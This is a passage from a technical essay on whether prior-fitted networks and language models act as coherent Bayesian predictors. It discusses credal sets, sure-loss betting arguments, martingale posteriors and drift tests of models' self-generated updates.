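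But the set describes the opponent, because it contains the opinions under which every bet in the scheme looks acceptable to the person who profits from it. When the agent's answers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the set has ε = 0.25 and allows each illness a probability between 0.25 and 0.5, so under every opinion in the set, the agent pays at least a fair price for each ticket. When the answers are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the largest suitable set has ε = 0.3. It allows the third illness a probability of up to 0.3, so under some of its opinions $0.20 is too little for that ticket, and the opponent doesn't sell it.

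For the coin network, ε is 1/60 and the set contains every probability of heads from 0.500 to 0.517, the same range that the second view attributes to the network. In Schervish and colleagues' model, though, the range belongs to someone who buys from the network at 0.500 and sells to it at 0.517. The theorem thus gives a good measure of how serious the disagreement is, but no reason to think that the network itself has a set of opinions.

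Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if an agent applies Bayes' rule to an incoherent prior, using coherent probabilities for the data given each parameter value, its incoherence almost surely shrinks to zero as data accumulate. They measure incoherence as the sure loss divided by the size of the stakes. The result doesn't cover the new errors that a trained network makes in each context, so it would be reassuring only for a network whose sole defect was its prior.

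### Why it is too easy to cover the answers

Some set of priors covers the forecasts of any coin predictor, however bad. A prior that puts all its mass on a heads probability of 0.9 forecasts 0.9 in every context. If the set has one such prior for every value between 0 and 1, then whatever the network forecasts in a given context, one of the priors gives the same forecast.

Requiring each prior in the set to be able to learn doesn't help. Suppose a network forecasts heads with probability 0.9 after ten tails in a row. A prior equivalent to having already seen 909 heads and 91 tails gives the same forecast, since 909/1010 = 0.9. This prior responds to data normally, but slowly. A prior like this exists for any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, in any context, so the mere existence of a set that covers all the outputs is no evidence for the second view.

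Scoring the set against actual outcomes runs into the same problem. In a 2011 paper, Seidenfeld and colleagues extend squared error to ranges by using the upper probability if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't. The range from 0.500 to 0.517 then gets a penalty of 0.234 if the coin lands heads and 0.250 if it lands tails. The single forecast 0.508 does worse in both cases, with penalties of 0.242 and 0.258. The range from 0 to 1, which conveys no information, gets no penalty at all. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore compare a forecast only with rivals that are at least as precise. They also prove that no scoring rule that produces a single number can always give a strict incentive to report one's true range, so they use several scores, ranked by priority.

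An advocate of the second view could respond by asking for the smallest set of priors that covers the network's outputs. This is reasonable for the changed coin rule, which needs only two priors, α = 0.75 for the forecast after one head and α = 1 for all the others. But a less regular network might need another prior for each new context, and the set would then be little more than a list of the network's outputs.

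### A committee whose members take turns

Even the two-member committee leaves out the most important part of the description, which is who answers when. If one member supplies each forecast for the second toss, there are four possible rules:

| Forecast after a head | Forecast after a tail | Average forecast for the second toss | Prior that gives both forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.500 | α = 0.75 |
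| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.500 | α = 1 |
| 0.700 | 0.333 | 0.517 | none |
| 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.483 | none |

All four stay within the committee's bounds. Only the first two match a prior, so the changed coin rule, which is the third, does not. The set fits all four equally well, so it can't explain why the network's forecasts drift upwards rather than downwards, or why they drift at all. Explaining the drift requires a further rule for choosing a prior from the set in each context.

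The table also shows a problem with the original example. Both members give heads on the second toss a probability of exactly 0.500, so the committee has no uncertainty about that probability. The figure of 0.517 lies outside the committee's range, even though each forecast used to calculate it lies inside, because it combines one member's forecast after a head with the other member's forecast after a tail. No member makes both forecasts. Adding a third member that gives heads a higher probability could bring 0.517 into the range, but the range for the second toss would then depend on the choice of that member rather than on any forecast the network made.

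Nor do the members protect an agent that switches between them. Suppose an agent treats each forecast of the changed coin rule as a fair price, and an opponent proposes these trades:

1. Before any toss, the agent sells a ticket that pays $100 if the second toss lands heads. At a probability of 0.500, the price is $50.
2. The agent also pays $18.33 for a ticket that pays $36.67 if the first toss lands heads.
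3. After the first toss, the agent buys back the $100 ticket, for $70.00 after a head or $33.33 after a tail.

After a head, the agent has received $50 and $36.67 and has paid $18.33 and $70. After a tail, it has received $50 and has paid $18.33 and $33.33. It loses $1.67 either way. Each trade seemed fair to at least one member of the committee at the time, but no member would have accepted the whole series.

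The agent avoids the loss if it treats the committee's bounds as limits on the prices it accepts. It will then buy the ticket back for at most $66.67 after a head, or $30 after a tail, which are the lowest valuations among the members. At those prices, the agent would gain $1.67 and the opponent would have no reason to begin trading. This works because the agent refuses some trades, but nothing in the network's output corresponds to a refusal. After one head, the network outputs 0.70, not a range from 0.667 to 0.70. A developer can add a refusal policy using one of several decision rules for credal sets, but that policy would be part of the agent and would not provide evidence about the network.

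A network can be trained to output a set. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes an image classifier that assigns belief to groups of classes as well as to single ones, which amounts to a credal set for each image. After training on one collection of photographs, it generally produced narrow sets for new images from that collection, while the widths varied much more for images from other collections. A standard PFN differs because its training loss evaluates only a single distribution.

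### What would count in favour of a set

A set of priors is a substantive hypothesis if it makes predictions that could fail. One such prediction is that its bounds should be stable. An analyst could estimate the set from some routes to a forecast, then check whether the answers from other routes fall within its bounds. In the wine example, the first estimates might go through the colour of the wine and the later ones through its acidity or alcohol content, with every route using the same data. The bounds would have to be narrow enough that the later answers could easily have fallen outside them. If every new route requires wider bounds, the set only summarizes past errors.

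The width should also respond correctly to data. For coin priors with α between 0.75 and 1, the range is as follows.

| Data | Range for the next toss | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.500 to 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0.667 to 0.700 | 0.033 |
| 8 heads in 10 tosses | 0.750 to 0.761 | 0.011 |
| 80 heads in 100 tosses | 0.794 to 0.796 | 0.001 |

The width can grow at first, since the priors in the set all give the same prediction before the first toss, but it soon shrinks because the data outweigh any difference between the priors. Errors from limited capacity don't have to shrink. Kang and colleagues' fixed-depth transformers moved further from the exact predictions as the context grew. If the range of a network's answers widened like this while relevant data accumulated, that range would be hard to describe as uncertainty about the coin.

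The most direct evidence would come from choices. If an agent built on the network declined bets priced between the bounds, without a programmer having added a rule to do so, the bounds would function as lower and upper probabilities. A PFN alone can't provide this evidence because it makes no choices. A larger system trained to act on such forecasts could in principle behave this way, and the second view would then explain behavior that "one prior plus error" does not.

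### Sets built from several networks

The second view looks more natural when there are several actual predictors. Hülskamp and colleagues found that separately trained copies of a tabular network often disagree. The spread of the copies' forecasts gives a range in each context, so there is no need to infer hidden members.

Researchers have several ways to turn such forecasts into credal sets. *probly* (2026) describes the *credal wrapper*, which finds the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class and includes every distribution within those ranges. Its version uses ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of their training. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) considers a tighter set, which contains only the networks' predictions and their weighted averages. If one network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3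 and 0.1, and another gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the wrapper's set also contains 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which no weighted average of the two predictions produces.

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, compute a lower probability for groups of classes as well as for single classes. Ten classes form 1,024 groups, so they use clustering to select the most relevant groups when there are many. To compare the resulting sets of distributions, they add the divergence between the truth and the nearest corner of the set to λ times a penalty for imprecision. Without the penalty, a set that contained every possible distribution would always get a perfect score. The user chooses λ according to how much precision the application needs, so the data alone don't determine which set is best.

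A single trained network is also enough to build a credal set. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) does this for TabPFN, among other models. The method raises or lowers the network's probability for one class by adding a constant to that class's score, and stops when the likelihood of the training data falls below a chosen fraction of its original value. For example, if a coin predictor forecasts the observed frequency of heads, its forecast after 8 heads in 10 tosses is 0.8, and a fraction of one half lets that forecast move anywhere between 0.63 and 0.92. The range should narrow with more data, and after 80 heads in 100 tosses it is 0.75 to 0.84.

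These ranges have little to do with incoherence, though. A predictor that followed one prior exactly would get a range too, because the method measures how far a forecast could move while remaining consistent with the data. Hofman and colleagues present the absence of a prior as an advantage of their approach. They also observe that there is no consensus on how to construct credal sets. This matters for the second view because two methods can assign different sets to the same network, and neither is clearly the set that the network "has".

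A set of predictions in each context does not necessarily come from a set of priors. Suppose one network follows the third row of the table of four rules, with forecasts of 0.700 after a head and 0.333 after a tail, and another follows the fourth, with 0.667 and 0.300. Their forecasts range from 0.667 to 0.700 after a head and from 0.300 to 0.333 after a tail. The two priors in the first two rows give exactly the same ranges, but neither network has a representing prior. An error that the networks share can also leave the right answer outside the set.

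The credal wrapper reduces its set to one distribution when it makes a prediction. It takes the point that lies the same fraction of the way from the lower to the upper bound of each class's range, with the fraction chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. An agent that treats those predictions as fair prices for bets loses the protection of the bounds and, unless the predictions are coherent, is again open to a sure loss.

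To find out whether an ensemble amounts to a set of priors, one has to test each network on its own updates. In the coin example, the two networks' average forecasts for the second toss would be 0.517 and 0.483, while both priors would give 0.500. The ensemble amounts to a set of priors only if every network passes this test in every context and meets the other conditions for exchangeability.

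## Third view: a prediction procedure with no prior

The first two views explain a network's predictions by looking for priors behind them, but on the third view this search is unnecessary. People who use a network need forecasts, which they can check against what happens, and a prior is only one way to generate forecasts. TabPFN's prior is an engineering choice, not anyone's opinion, so it isn't obvious why the network's forecasts should have to match it or any other prior.

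A Bayesian who forecasts heads with probability 0.75 can also use the prior to give a distribution for the coin's bias. The forecast alone doesn't show whether that distribution is narrow or wide. Scientists often care more about such distributions than about forecasts, for instance when they want to know how far a drug's true effect could be from their estimate. An advocate of the third view has to show that a procedure with no prior can supply these distributions too.

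### Uncertainty as missing data

In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue that uncertainty about a quantity comes from observations nobody has made yet. Someone who had seen every toss of a coin would know its long-run share of heads exactly. A forecaster can therefore simulate the missing tosses repeatedly, as in the rollouts that Aswadi and colleagues used to recover a prior, and see how much the share varies. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, with the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), the procedure is as follows.

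1. Forecast the next toss. The probability of heads is 9/12, or 0.75. Draw a simulated toss with that probability.
2. Add the simulated toss to the data and forecast again. The new forecast is 0.769 after a head and 0.692 after a tail.
3. Continue in the same way for, say, 1,000 tosses.
4. Compute the quantity of interest on the completed data. Here it is the share of heads among the ten real tosses and all the simulated ones.
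5. Return to the ten real tosses and repeat the whole simulation many times.

Each repetition ends with a different share. The distribution of these shares is the *martingale posterior*, and its spread measures the forecaster's uncertainty. In this example, the shares average 0.75 and have a standard deviation of about 0.12.

When the forecasts come from a prior, a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that the distribution of final estimates across simulations is the ordinary posterior, provided each simulation runs long enough. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 further draws, and the distribution of the final estimates was very close to the exact posterior. But the procedure uses only forecasts, so it can run on any prediction rule. The quantity of interest can also be something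 other than a parameter of the rule, such as a median or the slope of a line fitted to the completed data.

Researchers often call the method "prior-free". *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) explains that this means nobody specifies a prior for the parameter. A prior may still exist. For example, the Bayesian bootstrap draws each new observation at random from the earlier ones, so after 8 heads in 10 tosses it gives the next toss a 0.8 probability of heads. The simulated tosses after the tenth are exchangeable, and a prior represents them even though nobody wrote one down. The third view differs from the first only for rules that have no representing prior.

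### Why the simulated futures settle

The final share of heads is meaningful only if it would hardly change with a longer simulation. Fong and colleagues require that the forecasts in each simulated future converge to a limit, which can differ between futures, and that the average of these limits equal the current forecast. Both requirements follow from the martingale condition, which says that self-generated updates leave the forecast unchanged on average.

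A betting argument that goes back to Doob shows why the forecasts converge. Suppose a trader buys a $1 ticket on a distant toss whenever the forecast falls to 0.40 or below, and sells it when the forecast rises to 0.60 or above. Under the martingale condition, the trader's expected profit is zero by the rule's own probabilities. But every completed round earns at least $0.20, and a round still open when trading ends loses at most $0.40. The expected number of completed rounds therefore can't exceed two, however long the trading continues. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of levels, so the forecast can't swing between them forever.

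Once the forecast has settled near some value θ, every later toss lands heads with probability close to θ, whatever the most recent tosses were, so the sequence looks like tosses of a single coin with bias θ. Different simulated futures settle at different values, and the distribution of these values acts as a prior for the later tosses. A c.i.d. rule therefore becomes exchangeable in the limit, even if no prior fits its early forecasts.

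The limit may not be sensible, though. Exponential smoothing with 60% weight on the old forecast satisfies the martingale condition exactly. Each toss moves the forecast by 40% of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, however many tosses came before, so the forecast can settle only at 0 or 1. Even after 1,000 real tosses, if the current forecast is 0.7, then 70% of the simulated futures end in nothing but heads and the other 30% in nothing but tails. The martingale condition prevents the simulation from adding a bias on average, but it doesn't ensure that the limits have a reasonable spread across simulated futures.

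### How much drift a limit allows

Trained networks don't satisfy the martingale condition exactly, so the method can apply to them only if some drift is harmless. In *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, Battiston and Cappello (2025) limit the variation distance, at each step, between the current prediction for the next observation and the current prediction for the one after it. They call a sequence with such limits *almost conditionally identically distributed*. They prove that if the limits have a finite expected total, the predictions still converge and the sequence still becomes exchangeable in the long run. A drift of 0.05/n² at step n meets this requirement because its total stays below 0.09, whereas the total for a drift of 0.05/n grows without bound.

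The changed coin rule passes easily, because its forecast drifts only before the first toss and after one head. Its simulated futures therefore settle, and the resulting distribution of θ has density

1 − 0.1θ + 0.15θ²

which is close to the uniform prior's constant density of 1. As a prior, this density would give heads a probability of 0.504 on the first toss and 0.671 after one head. The rule itself gives 0.500 and 0.700. So the rule has a prior-like object in the limit, but that object doesn't produce its early forecasts. The rule also fails Fong and colleagues' second condition, because its limits average 0.504 and its current forecast is 0.500. Battiston and Cappello's theorem guarantees a limit, and only bounds how far the drift can shift the average.

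Several standard methods satisfy the weaker requirement, including forecasts based on kernel estimates (which smooth the observed data) and an online version of the random forest. Battiston and Cappello suggest that kernel methods therefore have an underlying statistical model, although their designers never specified one.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement further by letting upward and downward drifts cancel. Suppose the drifts are 0.05, −0.05/2, 0.05/3, −0.05/4 and so on. Their absolute values have an infinite sum, but with their signs included, the drifts add up to about 0.035. The predictions converge under these *signed conditions* and some technical assumptions.

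With stricter versions of the conditions, which require the drift to die away fast enough, Fortini and colleagues also prove a central limit theorem. After many observations, the forecast's remaining movement is a sum of many small and nearly unpredictable steps, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. For a coin, let gₖ be the forecast after k tosses. The approximate posterior for θ is then normal, with mean gₙ and variance Vₙ/n, where

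Vₙ = (1/n) Σ k²(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)², summed over k from 1 to n

With a uniform prior, toss k changes the forecast by the difference between the outcome and the old forecast, divided by k + 2. Multiplying by k approximately undoes this shrinkage, so Vₙ is close to θ(1 − θ). After 200 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, the standard deviation should be about 0.03. Fortini and colleagues applied the formula to a trained coin network with 200 such tosses, and the result closely matched the exact posterior. The formula uses only the network's forecasts on the real data, so it requires no simulated future data.

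### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer found that TabPFN violates the martingale condition, so Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, tested Battiston and Cappello's weaker condition. They gave TabPFN a table of 100 simulated cases with two inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, and had it generate 1,000 more outcomes. At regular points, they compared its current prediction with its expected next one. The total difference kept growing, which suggests a violation, but the test couldn't rule out rounding error as the cause. The individual differences were about as small as the model's rounding errors, and the sizes of random rounding errors also add up without limit.

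Fortini and colleagues had earlier tested TabPFN on a condition between Battiston and Cappello's and the signed ones. Those tests were also inconclusive, because the researchers had to estimate the expected next prediction from random samples, and the sampling noise hid the drift. They avoided this problem by using a coin network instead. A coin has only two outcomes, so the exact drift can be calculated from three passes of the network, one for the current forecast and one for the forecast after each outcome.

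Two identical networks, trained with a uniform prior for 600 and 50,000 steps, each generated 16 sequences of about 10,000 tosses. The average drift was a few millionths per toss. It shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n^1.16 for the briefly trained network and 1/n^1.11 for the other, both slightly faster than 1/n, the borderline between a finite and an infinite total. Longer training didn't speed up the decay, but it made the remaining drift much smaller relative to the typical random movement still to come. After 2,000 tosses, that ratio was about 80% for the briefly trained network and about 7% for the other.

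| Condition | Drift it allows | TabPFN | Coin network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale | None | Violated | Violated very slightly |
| Almost conditionally identically distributed | A finite expected total, with one limit for all events | Apparently violated, perhaps through rounding | Consistent |
| Quasi-martingale | A finite expected total for each event separately | Inconclusive | Consistent |
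| Signed | Any amount, if the ups and downs cancel | Untested | Consistent |

The last column covers only whether a limit exists. For the central limit theorem at its usual rate, the quasi-martingale version would require the drift to shrink faster than 1/n^1.5, and neither network's drift did. Both networks looked consistent with the signed version. These conditions apply to infinite sequences, so a finite experiment can reveal only large violations. The networks had also trained only on sequences of up to 1,024 tosses, and most of each sequence in the experiment lay beyond that length.

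### How well the method works on TabPFN

Ng and colleagues developed their method, TabMGP, without a guarantee of convergence. TabPFN doesn't predict inputs, so for each new row TabMGP copies the inputs of an earlier row chosen at random. It then draws an outcome from TabPFN's prediction and adds the row to the table. After 500 new rows, it fits a linear or logistic regression to the completed table and records the coefficients. It repeats this procedure a hundred times, and the recorded coefficients form the martingale posterior.

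Across 30 test problems, 19 of them based on real data, the coefficients generally settled within 500 new rows, though a few took up to 1,000. In a separate test, which exponential smoothing would fail, the spread narrowed around the true coefficients as the number of real rows grew. The researchers also checked how often a 95% region contained the true coefficients or, for real data, the coefficients for the full dataset. The rate was at least 90% on 26 of the 30 problems, and the lowest was 78%, on a simulated classification problem. On a dataset of wines, TabMGP's region contained the full-dataset coefficients 93% of the time, compared with 9% for a Bayesian baseline. That baseline is a weak comparison, though, because it took its prior from the same data and so counted the evidence twice.

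The central limit theorem gives similar results. Fortini and colleagues applied it to TabPFN on simulated tables with ten inputs and computed 95% bands for the true probability at 100 test points. With 1,000 rows of data, the bands contained the true value at 98% to 100% of individual points. With count data, the bands contained all 100 true values at once in only 48% of trials with 200 rows, and in 96% with 1,000 rows.

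The same experiment also tested a method by Nagler and Rügamer, who use TabPFN only for the first prediction because it violates the martingale condition. All later updates come from a formula that satisfies the condition exactly. More surprisingly, this method's bands never contained all the true values with 500 or more rows of the count data. Meeting the martingale condition was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for useful uncertainty estimates in these tests. Good coverage doesn't establish that a limit exists, since coverage is measured against the true values, not the network's own long-run behaviour.

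Measuring uncertainty by how much forecasts move can also understate it far from any known data. There, TabPFN tends to give all classes equal probability, and extra data elsewhere hardly change that forecast. Fortini and colleagues' method therefore gives a narrow range, as if there were little left to learn. They suggest that this could help in a search that should stay near known cases, such as one for stable molecules. For most other purposes, a user would expect a wide range for an unfamiliar case.

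### What if there is no limit?

A critic can object that a procedure that drifts under its own simulated data may never settle, and then the martingale posterior describes nothing. For example, a predictor might always forecast heads with a probability 0.01 above the share of heads so far. Each simulated toss raises the expected share by about 0.01/n, where n is the number of tosses so far. These increases have no finite total, so every simulated future eventually consists almost entirely of heads, whatever the real data were.

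Ng and colleagues' stability check would probably miss this. After 100 real tosses with 50 heads, 500 simulated tosses would raise the average share of heads by only 0.018, while the shares in different simulated futures would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. But the share would need around 5 × 10²³ tosses to get from one half to one, so the limit has no practical importance. Anyone who states in advance where the simulation will stop gets a definite answer, though here it would be slightly too high.

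The quantity of interest can also converge when the forecasts do not. If the predictor's error alternates between +0.01 and −0.01, its forecasts never settle, but the errors' effects on the share of heads cancel, so the share converges. Ng and colleagues note more generally that the known conditions are sufficient for a limit but not necessary. Some problems need no limit at all, such as Falck and colleagues' drug trial, where the simulation ends once every patient has a result.

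These replies justify using the method to estimate uncertainty, but they don't remove the incoherence. The simulation always builds its answer one observation at a time. If a user applies the order-blind version of the changed coin rule directly to a distant toss, the answer is 0.500, while the simulated futures average 0.504. The third view treats the simulated answer as the relevant one by convention, but gives no reason to think it is more accurate. An agent that uses both answers is still open to a sure loss.

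### Uncertainty about an unfinished calculation

The third view has a second form, which doesn't depend on simulation. The prior and the context determine the exact posterior predictive distribution, so finding it is a matter of calculation. A network of limited capacity can't finish the calculation, and its output might express uncertainty about the result. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

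Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate the problem using the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2. Probability theory distributes probability over possible states of the world, and this digit is 2 in all of them. An agent who gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would accept $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 2, and would lose $0.90 in every state. The agent's ten probabilities add up to one, but the agent can avoid a sure loss only by being certain that the digit is 2.

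Some philosophers have tried to accommodate such an agent by weakening the logical rules that its probabilities must obey. Seidenfeld and colleagues reply that people's ignorance of mathematics doesn't follow any tidy set of weaker rules, and that these proposals don't explain how the agent should make decisions. Another approach, based on an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, treats finding the digit as an ordinary statistical problem. A random point in a circle has probability 2/π of falling inside the largest square that fits in the circle. An assistant draws a huge number of points and tells a statistician how many fell in "a certain region", without revealing that the region is this square. The statistician can then estimate the probability by Bayes' rule, and the assistant converts the estimate into a digit of π. This works only because the assistant hides a relevant fact, and it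 is unclear how someone could specify in advance which mathematical facts to hide from themselves.

Seidenfeld and colleagues' own answer, first published in 2012, is to accept that the agent is incoherent and measure by how much. For a single forecast of a fixed quantity, one of their measures is the distance between the forecast and the true value. The agent who gives the digit 2 a probability of 0.1 has an incoherence of 0.9, and a partial calculation that raised the probability to 0.8 would reduce the incoherence to 0.2.

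They also show that an incoherent agent still has reason to use Bayes' rule. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen and the agent gives each a probability of 0.3. These add up to only 0.9, so an opponent can arrange bets that make the agent lose for certain, at a rate of 1/21 of the money it puts at risk. Now suppose the agent prices a bet on the third event that is cancelled if the second happens. Bayes' rule gives a price of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, and adding a bet at this price doesn't increase the rate of loss.

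The analogy with an amortized predictor is quite close in one respect. Suppose a coin network trains equally often on contexts of one and two tosses, with a uniform prior, but lacks the capacity to tell one head from two heads. It has to give the same forecast in both contexts, although the exact forecasts are 0.667 and 0.75. A single head comes up in half of the one-toss contexts and two heads in a third of the two-toss contexts, so the forecast with the lowest log loss is

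0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70

After one head, the changed coin rule forecasts heads with probability 0.70. This is also the correct probability for someone who knows only that the context was either one head or two heads. The network's limited capacity hides part of the data, as Good's assistant does, so the output is an average over the possible results of the full calculation. The forecasts are still incoherent. After one head, another head would leave the forecast at 0.70 and a tail would lower it to 0.50, so the expected next forecast is 0.64, when it should equal the current 0.70.

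The analogy fails in other respects. A person unsure of a digit can report how unsure they are, but the network outputs only the average, 0.70, so a user can't separate uncertainty about the coin from uncertainty about the calculation. The person can also keep calculating, whereas running a trained network again on the same input gives the same answer. New tosses don't help with the old calculation either, because they change the context and the network then does a new calculation, with a new error.

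The calculation also needs a prior to define its result. So under this form of the third view, the network's outputs don't come from a prior, but the training prior is still the target, much as it is under "one prior plus error". For TabPFN, no known method can compute that target, so nobody can tell how much of the calculation the network does not carry out.

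## Are the errors random or systematic?

"One prior plus error" is a useful description only if the errors behave like noise. The most direct way to check is to let a network update on data it generated. If its errors cancel over the possible updates, its forecasts will stay the same on average, as an exact Bayesian's would. If the forecasts consistently drift one way, no single prior produces them. The drift could still come from a set of priors, if one prior supplies the forecast before the update and another supplies it afterwards, or from a procedure with no prior, which allows any drift.

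### What a drift test can separate

A drift test holds one network and one context fixed, averages the forecast over many self-generated updates, and compares this average with the current forecast. It detects errors that change in a consistent direction as data arrive, but mostly misses constant errors. For example, a coin network whose forecasts are always slightly too high hardly drifts, because its forecasts are close to those of a different prior. It can pass the test even though it is systematically wrong relative to its training prior.

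The test also doesn't distinguish random training errors from consistent ones. Suppose two networks are trained in the same way from different random seeds, and after one head, one network's forecast drifts up by 0.02 and the other's drifts down by 0.02. Neither network has a representing prior, and both fail the test, but the drift averages zero across training runs. Both failures are compatible with describing the networks as "one prior plus training noise".

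Passing the test doesn't guarantee good forecasts, either. A rule that always forecasts the share of heads so far satisfies the martingale condition exactly from the first toss onwards. But after a single head, it gives heads a probability of 1 on the next toss, so its log loss is infinite if that toss is tails. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) argues more generally that consistency under a predictor's own forecasts is no substitute for predicting well under the process that generates the data.

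### Tests on language models

In 2024, Falck and colleagues ran drift tests on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and two sizes of GPT-3, all of which are now several generations old. They gave each model data from a simple known process, let it continue the sequence many times, and computed three statistics from the continuations.

1. The average of the first generated observation, compared with the average of later ones. For a coin, heads should be as common on the twentieth generated toss as on the first.
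2. The average product of a generated observation and the change that comes after it, meaning the difference between a later observation and the very next one. This should be zero.
3. The spread of the estimated parameter across continuations, which should shrink as the model sees more real data.

The product can reveal errors that cancel in the simple averages. Suppose a model overreacts to the latest toss. After a generated head, it gives the next toss a 0.60 probability of heads and later tosses 0.52. After a generated tail, these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.48. If heads and tails are equally likely, every toss has an average probability of 0.50, so the averages show no drift. The average product is 0.5 × (0.52 − 0.60) = −0.04, which shows the overreaction.

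Continuations are random samples, so even an exact Bayesian's statistics would vary a little. Falck and colleagues ran a reference Bayesian model through the same procedure and checked whether each language model's statistics fell within the reference's 95% range. The choice of reference prior hardly mattered. In one coin setting, replacing the uniform prior with a prior equivalent to seeing ten extra tails changed the range by about 0.0001, so a clear failure counts against nearly any smooth prior over the coin's bias.

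| Task | Observations shown | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean | 100 | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the reported comparison, both failed |

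In the clinical task, half the patients had a symptom, and the disease was present in 70% of those with the symptom and 30% of those without it. GPT-3.5 passed on the normal draws but deviated from the reference in other versions of that task. On the coins, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that the later models' training to follow instructions may explain this ordering.

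The spread measurements cover only a fair coin and short continuations. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. This check can catch a failure that the drift checks miss, because exponential smoothing would pass them but fail this one.

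Falck and colleagues expected long continuations to cause trouble. If a model has a small probability p of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the probability of at least one departure in m steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They kept most continuations short for this reason and designed their checks to tolerate occasional outliers. For the same reason, the failures on long coin sequences are hard to interpret. If the average share of heads rises by 0.02, every continuation may have drifted up by 0.02, or 4% of them may have become stuck on heads while the rest stayed at one half. The first is a systematic error in the forecasts, while the second is an occasional breakdown, which "one prior plus error" could accommodate more easily.

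A language model reads its data in order, so its next-step forecasts always define some joint distribution. If heads become more common along its continuations, no prior over a fixed bias fits, but the model may be treating the bias as changing over time, which is strange for a coin but consistent. This explanation doesn't work for an order-blind network, because it gives two different answers to the same question.

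Language models also have no single known training prior, so they are an imperfect guide to PFNs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) nevertheless cites Falck and colleagues' results as a reason not to rely on a PFN's own updates. Its other reason is practical, since computing forecasts along a simulated future of N observations takes time that grows at least as fast as N³ because the network must reread the growing dataset at every step.

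The more recent *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found almost the opposite pattern with a different design, in which a prompt leads a language model to generate a long sequence of answers to one question. The predictions violated the martingale condition early in the sequence and could later settle into stretches that satisfied it. The prompt was meant to encourage this settling, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one. Potash (2026) tested seven current models and found that four had inconsistencies that rephrasing could not remove, so the problem persists in some newer language models.

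### The incoherence ratio

Falck and colleagues' checks give a pass or a fail against a Bayesian reference. Reason and colleagues wanted a measure of how large a drift is, for any model, without a reference. Their procedure repeats the following round many times: draw an update from the model's own predictions, apply it, and record how far the forecast for the target moves. The *incoherence ratio* is

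(average movement)² / variance of the movement

For a coin, the movement is a change in the probability of heads. With several classes, it is a change in the whole list of class probabilities, and for continuous outcomes Reason and colleagues use a long list of numerical features of the predicted distribution. The changed coin rule gives these values for an update of one toss:

| Context | Current forecast | Next forecast after a head or a tail | Average movement | Variance | Ratio |
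|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.500 | 0.700 or 0.333 | +0.017 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| One head | 0.700 | 0.750 or 0.500 | −0.025 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| One tail | 0.333 | 0.500 or 0.250 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |

A ratio of r means that a share r/(1 + r) of the average squared movement is systematic. After one head, this share is 4.5%, and the other 95.5% depends on how the toss lands.

The ratio's denominator includes the model's legitimate response to data, so the ratio should not be read as bias divided by noise. Before any tosses, an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior moves from 0.500 to either 0.667 or 0.333, a variance of 0.028 that contains no error. If a network's current forecast is exact but its next forecast will be 0.01 too high whichever way the coin lands, its ratio before any tosses is 0.0001/0.028, or about 0.004. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more toss moves the exact forecast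 by only 0.005, and the same error of 0.01 gives a ratio of 4.2. The ratio is over a thousand times larger because each toss now changes the exact forecast much less. Reason and colleagues accordingly use the ratio to rank models only within one problem.

Errors that cancel also affect the denominator. If a network forecasts 0.70 after a head and 0.30 after a tail, both forecasts are wrong under the uniform prior. The ratio is still zero, but the variance rises from 0.028 to 0.040. Some models also add randomness when they update, which raises the variance and makes them look more coherent. Reason and colleagues show how to remove this added variance by updating twice on the same data with different random numbers. No similar method separates a model's errors from its proper response to the data, because both depend on the data.

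The average movement over a finite number of rounds, R, has a sampling variance equal to the variance of the movement divided by R. The researchers subtract this sampling variance from the squared average when they estimate the ratio, so estimates for a coherent model fall on both sides of zero.

### A test based on betting

A small positive estimate might come from chance. To decide whether a model is exactly coherent, Reason and colleagues use a sequential test that works like a gambler looking for a pattern in the model's movements:

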